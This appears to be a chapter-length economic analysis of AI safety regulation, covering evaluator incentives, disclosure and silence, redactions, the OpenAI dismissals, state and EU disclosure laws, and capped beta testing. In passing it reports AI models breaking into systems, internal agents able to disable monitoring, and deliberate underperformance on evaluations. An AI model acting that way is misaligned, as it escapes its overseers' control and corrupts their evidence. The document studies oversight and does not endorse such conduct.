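Hiring a second evaluator can reduce the fine that the developer's bet requires. Suppose each evaluator's signal matches the developer's with probability *q*, and the evaluators err independently. The regulator rewards a developer that reports a good signal if both evaluators agree, and fines it otherwise. With *n* evaluators, a fair bet deters a developer that would gain *G* by misreporting if the fine is at least *G*/(1 − ((1 − *q*)/*q*)ⁿ). At *q* = 0.55 and *G* = 10, a second evaluator reduces the fine from 55 to about 30, but the reward rises from 45 to about 70 because an honest developer wins less often. The developer therefore needs fewer assets to cover the fine, while the regulator needs more money to cover the reward.

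These figures depend on the evaluators' mistakes being independent. Suppose the second evaluator runs the same tests as the first and always gets the same result, but the regulator doesn't know this and sets the fine at 30 and the reward at 70. If a developer with a bad signal claims a good one, both evaluators will support the claim 45 percent of the time. The developer then gains about 15 on average from the fine and reward, when it would have lost 10 if the evaluators were independent, and it also keeps whatever it gains from the lie. Overestimating the evaluators' independence is therefore worse than having only one evaluator.

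Shared methods also weaken the evidence. If one model in five is dangerous and a test catches a third of the dangerous ones, a model with a clean result still has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. A clean result from a second, independent test with the same detection rate lowers this to 10 percent. If the second evaluator uses the same prompts and tools, and would miss the same dangerous models, the chance stays at 14 percent.

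If a developer leaves something out of the records it selects for evaluators, every evaluator that relies on those records will miss it, even if the evaluators think differently. In their investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, METR and Redwood Research both depended on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Two evaluators would give more independent evidence if each drew its own random sample of the logs, chose its own methods and submitted its findings before seeing the other's.

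For one report to check another, both also need to examine the same question. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 bring in four evaluators, but mostly for different tasks, so one evaluator's report is little help in checking another's. Dividing the work lets them examine more questions, which may well be the better use of scarce teams. A regulator that wanted cross-checks could assign a small part of each task to a second team, without telling the first team which part.

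Paying evaluators according to each other's reports can also discourage them from reporting their most useful findings. Miller and colleagues assume that every evaluator sees the same kind of signal and that their errors are independent given the product's quality. The flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system was hard to spot without inside knowledge. An evaluator that finds such a flaw expects a second evaluator to miss it and report a clean result, so under peer prediction it would score better by reporting a clean result too.

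## Disclosing evidence and drawing conclusions from silence

A bet on the evaluator's result can't reveal a danger that only the developer could find. But the developer may have hard evidence about that danger, such as a test log, which it can withhold but not forge.

Suppose the developer's signal in the release example is such a log. The regulator allows release whenever the evaluator's signal is good, and otherwise only if the developer shows a good log. Every developer with a good log shows it, and a developer with a bad log can't do the same. This rule achieves the first-best average value of 3 without fees, liability or bets. The revelation principle does not rule this out, because the clerk argument fails once messages contain evidence.

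The regulator in this example knows which log to ask for. More often, a developer publishes some of its evidence and readers have to decide what to conclude from what it left out.

### Why silence can reveal bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may disclose everything, even if no law requires it. Suppose AI models have five equally common risk levels, with expected harm to their users of 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Customers would pay 20 for a harmless model and subtract whatever harm they expect. Each developer has proof of its own model's level and can publish it for free.

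If nobody publishes anything, customers expect a harm of 8, the average of all five levels, and pay 12. Developers at harm levels 2 and 5 could get 18 and 15 by publishing their proof, so they do. Customers then know that a silent developer has a harm level of 8, 11 or 14, and they lower the price they will pay.

| Levels still silent | Harm customers expect after silence | Price after silence | Who gains by publishing |
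|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 8 | 12 | Developers at 2 and 5 |
| 8, 11, 14 | 11 | 9 | The developer at 8 |
| 11, 14 | 12.5 | 7.5 | The developer at 11 |
| 14 | 14 | 6 | Nobody |

At the end, the developer at 14 may still be silent, but customers know its level. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that unraveling does not depend on having five levels. Customers pay silent developers a price that reflects the average model in the silent group, so the best developers in that group always do better by publishing.

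The argument assumes that customers know every developer has evidence, that publishing it has no downside for the developer, and that customers draw the right conclusion when a developer publishes nothing. Each assumption fails to some extent for frontier AI. If all three held, disclosure laws would add little.

### Developers that may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. Similarly, an AI developer may have nothing to disclose because it didn't run a particular test or because its monitoring missed an incident, as Anthropic's at first did. Developers usually can't prove that they have no information, so one that is withholding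 bad news can pass for one that has nothing to report.

Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the safest, and a developer's payoff is the quality that its audience expects. A share *h* of developers hold evidence of their model's quality. Those above some threshold *T* publish it and those below stay silent. The silent group then has two parts:

- developers without evidence, who make up 1 − *h* of all developers and have an average quality of 1/2
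- developers who are hiding evidence, who make up *hT* of all developers and have an average quality of *T*/2

The average quality of the whole silent group is therefore

[(1 − *h*)/2 + *hT*²/2] / [(1 − *h*) + *hT*].

A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this average equals *T*. Multiplying out gives *hT*² + 2(1 − *h*)*T* − (1 − *h*) = 0, and the positive solution is *T* = √(1 − *h*) / (1 + √(1 − *h*)).

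| Share of developers with evidence | Silence is the best choice below | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A few developers without evidence can protect many who are hiding it, because the audience cannot tell the two groups apart. When 99 percent of developers hold evidence, a tenth of all developers still disclose nothing, and nine in ten of those are hiding evidence. This doubt also hurts developers who honestly have nothing to disclose. When 90 percent hold evidence (*h* = 0.9), the audience values a model with no evidence at 0.24, although such models have an average quality of 0.5.

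A regulator faces the same ambiguity. Suppose it allows release only if it expects a model's quality to be at least 0.3, and every developer that can prove its model meets this threshold does so. If half of developers hold evidence, the average quality among the silent ones is about 0.42, so the regulator allows them all to release, including those with proof that their model is below 0.3. If 90 percent hold evidence, the average among the silent ones is about 0.25, so the regulator refuses them all, including the tenth of developers who have no evidence.

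Higher stakes do not by themselves make developers more open. Smith shows that if quality follows a bell curve, the chance of disclosure depends only on how many developers hold evidence, not on the average quality or its spread. When models vary more, more of them are very bad, but the audience also becomes more suspicious of silence, and the two effects cancel out.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

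Robert Verrecchia (1983) instead explained silence by the cost of disclosure. In his model everyone knows that the firm has evidence, but disclosing it costs the firm *c*. Suppose again that the quality of developers' models is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If developers below a threshold *T* stay silent, their models have an average quality of *T*/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which yields *T* − *c*, and by staying silent, which yields *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If disclosure costs 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent and the audience values their models at 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

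The two explanations reinforce each other. If half of developers hold evidence and disclosure costs 0.1, silence is the best choice for any developer whose model rates below about 0.52, so even some developers with slightly better than average models withhold their evidence.

Disclosure can expose a frontier developer's trade secrets. For example, a full account of a dangerous-capability test might show rivals how the company trained its model. The developer bears this loss, while rivals and the public may benefit from what they learn, so a developer will withhold some evidence that would be worth publishing overall. In contrast, publishing details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a system would mainly harm people other than the developer.

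The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* tries to limit the harm disclosure can do by restricting more dangerous information to smaller audiences. The forum, an industry body, would publish a study's high-level findings and limitations, share detailed methods and threat models within trusted networks, and disclose specific vulnerabilities only in private. At least some people outside the company would then see evidence that it would otherwise keep to itself. But the forum says the tier for many items, including the high-level findings, may depend on the results. If developers move alarming findings out of the public tier, readers who know about this practice can treat a public report without any findings as a warning.

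Verrecchia assumed that disclosure costs the same whatever the evidence shows. But bad news can bring lawsuits and stricter rules, which makes it more expensive to disclose than good news. Companies still disclose bad news, as Anthropic did when it reported the break-ins by its own models. Smith notes that managers do this more often than models like Verrecchia's can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for having kept quiet.

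### How people interpret silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Disclosure was free and receivers knew that every sender had a number, so only the third premise was in doubt. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should have shown it, and receivers should have guessed 1 after silence.

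Senders showed high numbers but withheld low ones. On average, they predicted the receivers' guesses accurately, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, so withholding low numbers made sense. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 after silence, senders with a 1 or a 2 do best to say nothing, and the receivers' guess is one point too high on average.

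The same mistake would weaken unraveling among the five developers. Suppose half of the customers treat every silent developer as average and subtract 8, while the other half draw the right conclusion from silence. If the developers at 11 and 14 stay silent, the second group subtracts 12.5, and the average deduction is 10.25. Both developers gain by staying silent, and the trusting customers pay 4.5 too much on average.

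Readers of AI safety reports are worse off than the participants in the laboratory experiment because they rarely find out what a report left out. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

A standard checklist is one way to do this, since it lets readers notice an omission without already knowing what a good report contains. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes one for AI evaluations, based on a survey of 28 earlier works. It covers who the auditors were, what they examined, which methods they used, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies a similar framework, STREAM, to the chemical and biological tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported for three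 models in spring 2025. Those reports were among the most detailed available, so they are a favourable sample.

People can also misjudge the information they have. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants had ten rounds of tasks, each of which they could do themselves or delegate to an AI system from a pool. Participants who saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data chose better systems than those who saw nothing. But even participants who saw both measures delegated only about 58 percent of predictions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost about 20 percent compared with delegating everything. Because the experimenters decided what to reveal, the study tested how people use information, not how they interpret a seller's silence. It suggests that publishing more does not guarantee better decisions by the public, and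 that a specialist reader, such as a regulator, may also be needed.

### Control over what evaluators publish

An evaluator working inside a developer collects its own evidence, but its contract determines how much of it anyone else will see. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

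Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October, reported that the private talks went differently. Two people familiar with the matter said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but a company's definition of "confidential" can easily include facts about a model's risks.

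Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports until they have established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

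Evaluators had not always had that right. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system in a summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. CNA reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, unlike in some earlier evaluations, and that they expected more transparency in future. Readers of the summary could not tell whether a topic was missing because the evaluators had found nothing or because OpenAI had removed it.

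Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI addresses this ambiguity. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's description of the terms:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.
- Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
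- If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Apollo's two reports are also to list the questions it could not assess. This fits Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September, which centre on assessing specific claims and reporting the results publicly. If an evaluator announces in advance that it will assess four claims, readers can see if it reports conclusions on only three. OpenAI has argued that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test was designed to check.

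### Why it helps to report what is missing

If evaluators have the right to report a gap, readers can tell a redacted finding from a question on which there is no evidence. Suppose that evaluators have evidence about half of the questions they examine, that publishing it reveals secrets worth 0.1 to the developer, and that the developer can remove any finding. Without the right to report gaps, the developer suppresses every result below 0.52, and readers value each missing result at 0.42.

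If the evaluator can say which findings the developer removed, readers value a question without evidence at 0.5 and a redacted finding much lower. The developer then does best to suppress only results below 0.2, which readers value at 0.1. The report now includes a result of 0.3, which the developer would previously have hidden. The developer can redact as much as before, but it redacts less because readers can tell when it does.

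This only partly restores unraveling, because some redactions really do protect secrets. Suppose one finding in five is unfavourable and a developer redacts all of these. If it also redacts a tenth of the favourable findings, a redacted finding has a 71 percent chance of being unfavourable. If it redacts half of the favourable findings, the chance falls to 33 percent. A developer can therefore make its redactions look less suspicious by redacting more favourable findings.

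The evaluator's explanation matters because the evaluator has seen the redacted evidence. Apollo could write that a redaction does not affect its conclusion, or that the missing material is the main reason for its doubts. It can also publish a conclusion while OpenAI withholds some of the supporting evidence. Readers then have to trust Apollo because they can't check that evidence themselves.

An attestation has a similar role for information from interviews. An employee's remark to an evaluator isn't hard evidence, because the employee may be mistaken or exaggerating. If OpenAI formally confirms the remark, the company becomes answerable for it. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the remark may be false, or true but embarrassing, or OpenAI's lawyers may advise against signing anything. Apollo may report the refusal, and if OpenAI often refuses on one topic but readily attests on others,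 readers can draw conclusions from the pattern.

Evaluators can also choose to withhold information themselves. Apollo Research restricts what it shares when its research could pose risks in the wrong hands, so OpenAI will not be responsible for every missing detail. Evaluators may also fear losing access. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident, and the two groups edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing and that they stood by their findings. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. A right to report gaps helps readers less if the evaluator hesitates to use it.

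### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can report a gap only if it knows that something is missing. METR and Redwood Research got a more complete set of transcripts on the last of their three visits to OpenAI, after they themselves noticed gaps in the data. Employees can also tell evaluators what to ask for, and this became the subject of a bitter dispute in early October 2026.

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, gives both sides' accounts.

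Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. In a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that talking to METR was his job, and that he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

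OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The three had written to the company's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. METR declined to comment.

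OpenAI has not published the evidence for its accusations, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI mentioned a further breach of trust but did not say whether it had told the employees what the breach was. He also reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. Their belief is the kind of inference from silence that Dye's model describes, but it is weak here because employers often say little about dismissals even when they have good grounds.

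Whichever account is right, the dismissals may affect what evaluators learn. The three said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An employee who isn't sure what counts as helping an evaluator and what counts as leaking secrets has good reason to say less than the rules allow. Evaluators then hear about fewer records, and readers can be less sure that a report with no apparent gaps is complete. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would reduce this uncertainty and make it easier for OpenAI to justify dismissing someone who breaks them.

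### What the law requires developers to disclose

Disclosure laws can support unraveling by revealing that evidence exists, making disclosure less burdensome, or sending the evidence to readers who know how to interpret it. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison of the rules in California, New York and the EU.

| Rule | What developers must disclose | Recipient | How it supports unraveling | What it leaves open |
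|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use every quarter; incidents within 15 days | State authorities, in confidence | A missing summary is noticeable; confidentiality protects secrets | No underlying test data; no register of developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours | State authorities, in confidence | A register shows which developers owe reports | No register of internal systems; no whistleblower protection |
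| EU code of practice | A detailed report on each model placed on the market; serious incidents throughout a model's life | The EU's AI Office | Required evaluations mean that evidence should exist | Only a general safety framework for models used internally |

The EU code does the most to establish that a developer has evidence. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the code requires scientifically rigorous evaluations, including efforts to stop a model from deliberately underperforming. A company that follows the code can't plausibly say that it never tested a model it has put on the market. But the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, so silence between assessments is still ambiguous.

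Kwon and Casper point out that pharmaceutical companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before they start testing. The regulator therefore knows which results to expect and can ask about any that don't arrive. A similar register of dangerous-capability tests would let an AI regulator treat a missing result as a sign that the result was bad, without being unfair to developers who had no result to report.

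Deadlines for reporting incidents do much less. A developer that reports nothing may have had no incident, missed one, or hidden one. A shorter deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, doesn't help the regulator tell these cases apart. A developer that keeps poor logs can honestly report very little, and a duty to disclose what it finds may discourage it from looking.

Confidential reporting gives developers less to lose from disclosure, because reports that go only to the state do not reveal their secrets to rivals. It may also lead to better interpretation. A state office that reads reports from several companies every quarter, and later learns which of them had incidents, gets some of the repeated feedback that made receivers more suspicious in laboratory experiments, which the public does not get. But the office relies on summaries that developers write, and none of the three sets of rules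 gives it the embedded access that some evaluators now have. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in either the California or the New York law.

SB 53 has a provision similar to Apollo's right to explain redactions under OpenAI's agreement. When publishing the documents the law requires, a developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The developer writes this explanation itself, and it has more reason than Apollo to play down what is missing.

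SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, which can help the state learn that evidence exists. The protections cover reports to public authorities and to people with responsibility inside the company, but not conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR. They therefore would not clearly cover the conduct at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee disclosure. Dye (2013) models firms that must disclose important information but weigh what they would lose by disclosing it against the risk of a penalty for hiding it. If hiding a finding is worth 6 to a developer and carries a 25 percent chance of a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is only 5, so the developer hides the finding.

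Other laws can make openness riskier for companies. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and the safety of its model development. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and that its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" conceal the full extent of its violations. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

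Part of Bonta's case relies on those disclosures. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites OpenAI's own reports that its internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, but they would have a reason to publish more if the court also penalizes OpenAI for what it left out. Which incentive is stronger will depend on whether courts treat a company that reports its own failures more leniently than one whose failures are discovered another way.

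## Deciding whether to test, and who decides on release

A developer that never runs a test has no bad result to disclose. Developers choose how much to test, and their choice depends on what they will have to do with the results. The disclosure models so far leave out this choice and take the share of developers with evidence as given.

### A test that can block release

In the release example without an evaluator, the developer earns 10 from releasing its model, which it has not yet examined. It can pay 0.3 for a test that reveals its signal, which is equally likely to be good or bad. As with the evaluator's signal earlier, release is worth 10 − 5 = 5 in total after a good result and 10 − 11 = −1 after a bad one. Releasing the model untested is worth 2 on average. Testing it and releasing only after a good result is worth 5 / 2 = 2.5 on average, or 2.2 after paying for the test, so the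 test is worth running.

Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose any test result and blocks release after a bad one, but allows the release of untested models. The developer earns 10 if it doesn't test and an average of 10 / 2 − 0.3 = 4.7 if it does. So it doesn't test, and it has no results to disclose.

This developer would have no reason to test even without the duty, because it gains nothing from the result. Real developers usually gain something. Suppose the test data is worth 1 to the developer in building its next model, whatever the result.

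| Rule | Developer earns if untested | Developer earns if tested | Does it test? | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 10 | 10.7 | Yes | 2.7 |
| Duty to disclose, untested models allowed | 10 | 5.7 | No | 2 |
| Duty to disclose, release requires a test | 0 | 5.7 | Yes | 3.2 |

Under the duty to disclose, the developer no longer does the testing it would otherwise have done for its own reasons, and the total benefit falls from 2.7 to 2. If release also requires a test, the developer resumes testing and the total rises to 3.2.

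Full liability would also lead the developer to test. In the original example, the developer would earn 10 − 8 = 2 without testing and (10 − 5) / 2 − 0.3 = 2.2 with testing. But at half liability, it would still earn 4.5 by releasing after a bad result, so it would release anyway and the test would be a waste of money. It would test only if it had to pay for more than about 96 percent of the harm.

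Under a testing requirement, developers will run the test even when it costs more than it is worth. If the test in the original example cost 2, the developer would still earn 3 by running it, but the total benefit would be 0.5, less than the 2 from releasing every model untested. The regulator also has to define what counts as a test, because a developer that could choose its own would earn 9.7 with one that every model passes.

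### What customers conclude about an untested product

Economists first studied the decision to test in markets where the harm falls on customers, who pay less for a product they think is dangerous. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In their model, testing is free. Without a duty to disclose, a seller loses nothing by testing in private. Customers therefore assume that every seller has tested, and unraveling leads sellers to publish. Under a duty to disclose, customers can believe a seller that says it hasn't tested, so some sellers prefer not to test.

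In the earlier example, harm levels of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 are equally common. Customers pay 20 minus the expected harm, so models at these levels sell for 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6, or 12 on average. Under a duty to disclose, an untested model also sells for 12. A developer therefore gains nothing on average by testing, and a test cost of 1 is enough to deter it from doing so.

Without the duty, every developer ends up testing its model. If customers paid 12 for a model with no published result, a developer could test its model and publish the result only if it was level 2 or 5. It would then earn 13.8 on average, or 12.8 after paying 1 for the test, so every developer tests. Customers soon learn to take silence to mean level 14, and the average price returns to 12. Each developer has then spent 1 on the test without earning more on average.

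Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) distinguishes information with social value from "mere foreknowledge". The tests in this example yield only foreknowledge. Their results change what each customer pays, but every model is worth selling whatever the result, because even the worst one benefits customers more than it harms them.

If the harm at the worst level were 24 instead of 14, a test would have social value because it could prevent a sale that does more harm than good. An untested model would now sell for 10. Testing would prevent a loss of 4 in one case out of five, an average gain of 0.8. Under a duty to disclose, the developer's own gain from testing is also 0.8, so it tests exactly when the test is worth its cost. If it could hide bad results from customers who assumed that nobody had tested, it would pay up to 3 for a test. Shavell concludes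 that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation and that disclosure should be mandatory for sellers. He makes an exception for buyers, who may not look for socially valuable information unless they have the right to stay silent about it.

Shavell argues for mandatory disclosure on the assumption that sellers know no more than buyers before they investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* drops this assumption and finds that mandatory disclosure no longer achieves the first-best outcome, and that voluntary disclosure can do better under certain conditions. This second analysis fits AI developers, who know a model's training history before they run any formal test.

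### When the right to stay silent helps

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, even if firms initially know no more than customers about their products' risks. In their model, each firm sells a different product and can pay to learn how harmful it is, at a cost only the firm knows. Customers value the product differently, so the firm can't charge each of them the full amount they value it at, and some of the benefit of better information goes to customers. Firms may therefore test too little under mandatory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure makes testing more attractive because firms can hide bad results.

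Suppose that customers' valuations of a harmless model are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and that the harm to each user is equally likely to be 0 or 16. If customers know the harm is 0, the developer does best to charge 10 and sell to half of them, earning 5 per potential customer. If they know it is 16, the developer charges 2, sells to a tenth of them and earns 0.2. Under a duty to disclose, customers expect a harm of 8 from an untested model, so the developer charges 6, sells to 30 percent of them and earns 1.8. Testing thus raises the developer's average earnings from 1.8 to 2.6, a gain of 0.8. Including the benefit to customers, the total gain is 1.2.

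| Cost of the test | Total benefit under a duty to disclose | Total benefit if silence is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 (tests) | 3.4 (tests) |
| 1 | 2.7 (does not test) | 2.9 (tests) |
| 1.4 | 2.7 (does not test) | 2.5 (tests) |

If the test costs 1, it is worth running, but the developer runs it only if it can stay silent about a bad result. If the test costs 1.4, it is not worth running, but the developer runs it anyway if it can stay silent. Customers in this example always draw the right conclusion from silence because every developer faces the same cost. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, costs differ, so some bad results stay hidden, as they do in Dye's model. This is a further disadvantage of voluntary disclosure.

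If firms are strictly liable, customers expect compensation for any harm and don't need to know about the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If firms are liable only for negligence, they take enough care to avoid liability, so customers bear the remaining harm, and either rule can again be better.

These arguments for a right to silence depend on customers paying more for safer products, so they are much weaker when a model mainly endangers people other than its customers. In the release example, customers pay 10 whatever the test shows, so allowing silence gives the developer no extra reason to test.

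Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should require them to disclose their findings. In practice, governments regulate testing only partly. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A rule that names specific AI tests would probably leave similar gaps, and new models would create more.

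How hard the required test should be is a separate question. According to *Test Design*, sellers that choose their own tests tend to choose simple pass/fail certification, and a planner could get a better result and spend less on testing by raising the standard for a pass.

### A developer more optimistic than society

Even if a developer has to test its model, it may disagree with the regulator about whether the model is safe enough to release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that honestly expects less harm than society does. The developer and society have the same evidence, but they disagree because they started with different opinions.

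Their model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its AI model to everyone or only to a limited number of users, which is called a *beta test*. A larger test is more likely to produce information about harm, but also exposes more people to any harm. In the second period, the developer can release the AI model widely or withdraw it. Everyone sees the test results.

An example with convenient numbers shows how this works. A society has 1,000 people, each of whom would pay 10 per period to use the model. Each user causes harm to the population of either 2 or 98 per period. The regulator considers the two equally likely and expects 50, while the developer puts the chance of 98 at only 5 percent and expects 6.8. The developer bears none of the harm unless a tax makes it pay. A test on *m* people reveals the true harm with probability √(*m*/100), so 100 people are enough for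 certainty. (In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a successful test reduces the uncertainty without removing it.)

By the regulator's estimate, each test user costs society 50 − 10 = 40. If the test shows that the harm is 2, releasing the model to all 1,000 people in the second period gains 8,000. This outcome has a prior chance of one-half, so the average gain from a successful test is 4,000. The best test size *m* maximizes

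4,000 × √(*m*/100) − 40*m*,

which gives *m* = 25. A test on 25 people costs 1,000 and has a 50 percent chance of success, worth 2,000, so the net gain is 1,000. Releasing the model to everyone in the first period would cost 40,000 in that period alone.

Without regulation or liability, the developer in this example would release the model to everyone at once. Developers that bear part of the harm may choose to test. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about risks before releasing it more widely.

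### Why taxes on harm fall short

The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm, which works here if the developer shares the regulator's beliefs. Suppose the developer must pay for all the harm that occurs. If it thinks the two levels of harm are equally likely, it expects to lose 40 per user from immediate release, and it chooses a test on 25 people for the same reasons the regulator would. But the optimistic developer expects to pay only 6.8 per user and keep 3.2, so it releases the model to all 1,000 people. Any developer that puts the chance of the higher harm below about 8 percent does the same. No penalty for the harm, however large, affects a developer that is certain the harm will not occur.

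The regulator could instead tax the developer on the harm the regulator expects, so the developer's beliefs don't affect what it owes. The tax is 50 per user in the first period and, after a successful test, either 2 or 98 in the second. In the second period, the developer releases only a model that is worth releasing. But in the first period it tests too widely, because it is more confident than the regulator that the test will lead to profitable sales. It expects a successful test to be worth 7,600, while the regulator expects 4,000, and it tests on about 90 people. By the regulator's estimate, the net gain falls from 1,000 to 190.

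A higher tax would correct this if all developers were equally optimistic. At a tax of 86 per user, the optimistic developer tests on 25 people. But a developer that shares the regulator's beliefs would test on only about 7, so any single tax rate is wrong for one of them.

Guerreiro and colleagues derive a tax that adjusts to each developer's beliefs by taking away the extra profit an optimist expects from the test. At a test size of 25, the adjustment for the optimistic developer is (7,600 − 4,000) × 0.5 = 1,800. A pessimist pays no adjustment. If the regulator has to ask developers what they believe, the optimist can save 1,800 by pretending to be a pessimist, and would then go back to testing on 90 people.

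### A capped test followed by approval or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a solution that does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. In the first period, the regulator allows full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise limits the number of users to the best test size. In the second, it uses the test results to decide between full release and withdrawal.

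In the example, the regulator sets a cap of 25. However optimistic the developer is, it wants more than 25 users, so it sells all 25 licences. The regulator then approves the model for everyone if the test shows a harm of 2, and orders the developer to withdraw it if the test shows a harm of 98 or produces no information. Society gets a net gain of 1,000, which is the first-best outcome by the regulator's estimate.

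The cap works because the model assumes that no developer is more cautious than society. A more cautious developer might test on fewer users than the regulator wanted. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could work as well as the cap if it confiscated the developer's revenue unless the developer chose the right number of users. Under either rule, the regulator decides how many users to test on, so the developer's opinion about the risk is irrelevant.

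A capped test followed by a decision on release also reaches the first-best when the model harms its own users, whether or not they expect the harm. Users who expect it pay less for the model, which restrains the developer. If they overlook it, for instance because they don't notice how reliance on a chatbot affects their memory, the developer can charge the full price and has even more reason to release too widely.

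### Limited liability and irreversible release

Limited liability strengthens the case for a cap. Guerreiro and colleagues assume here that a developer cannot pay more in tax than it earns in the same period, and that it shares the regulator's beliefs. Under a tax on actual harm, a developer that earns 10 per user pays 2 if the harm is low and 10 if it is high. It keeps 4 on average, so it releases the model to everyone, even though it knows that the expected harm to society is 40 per user.

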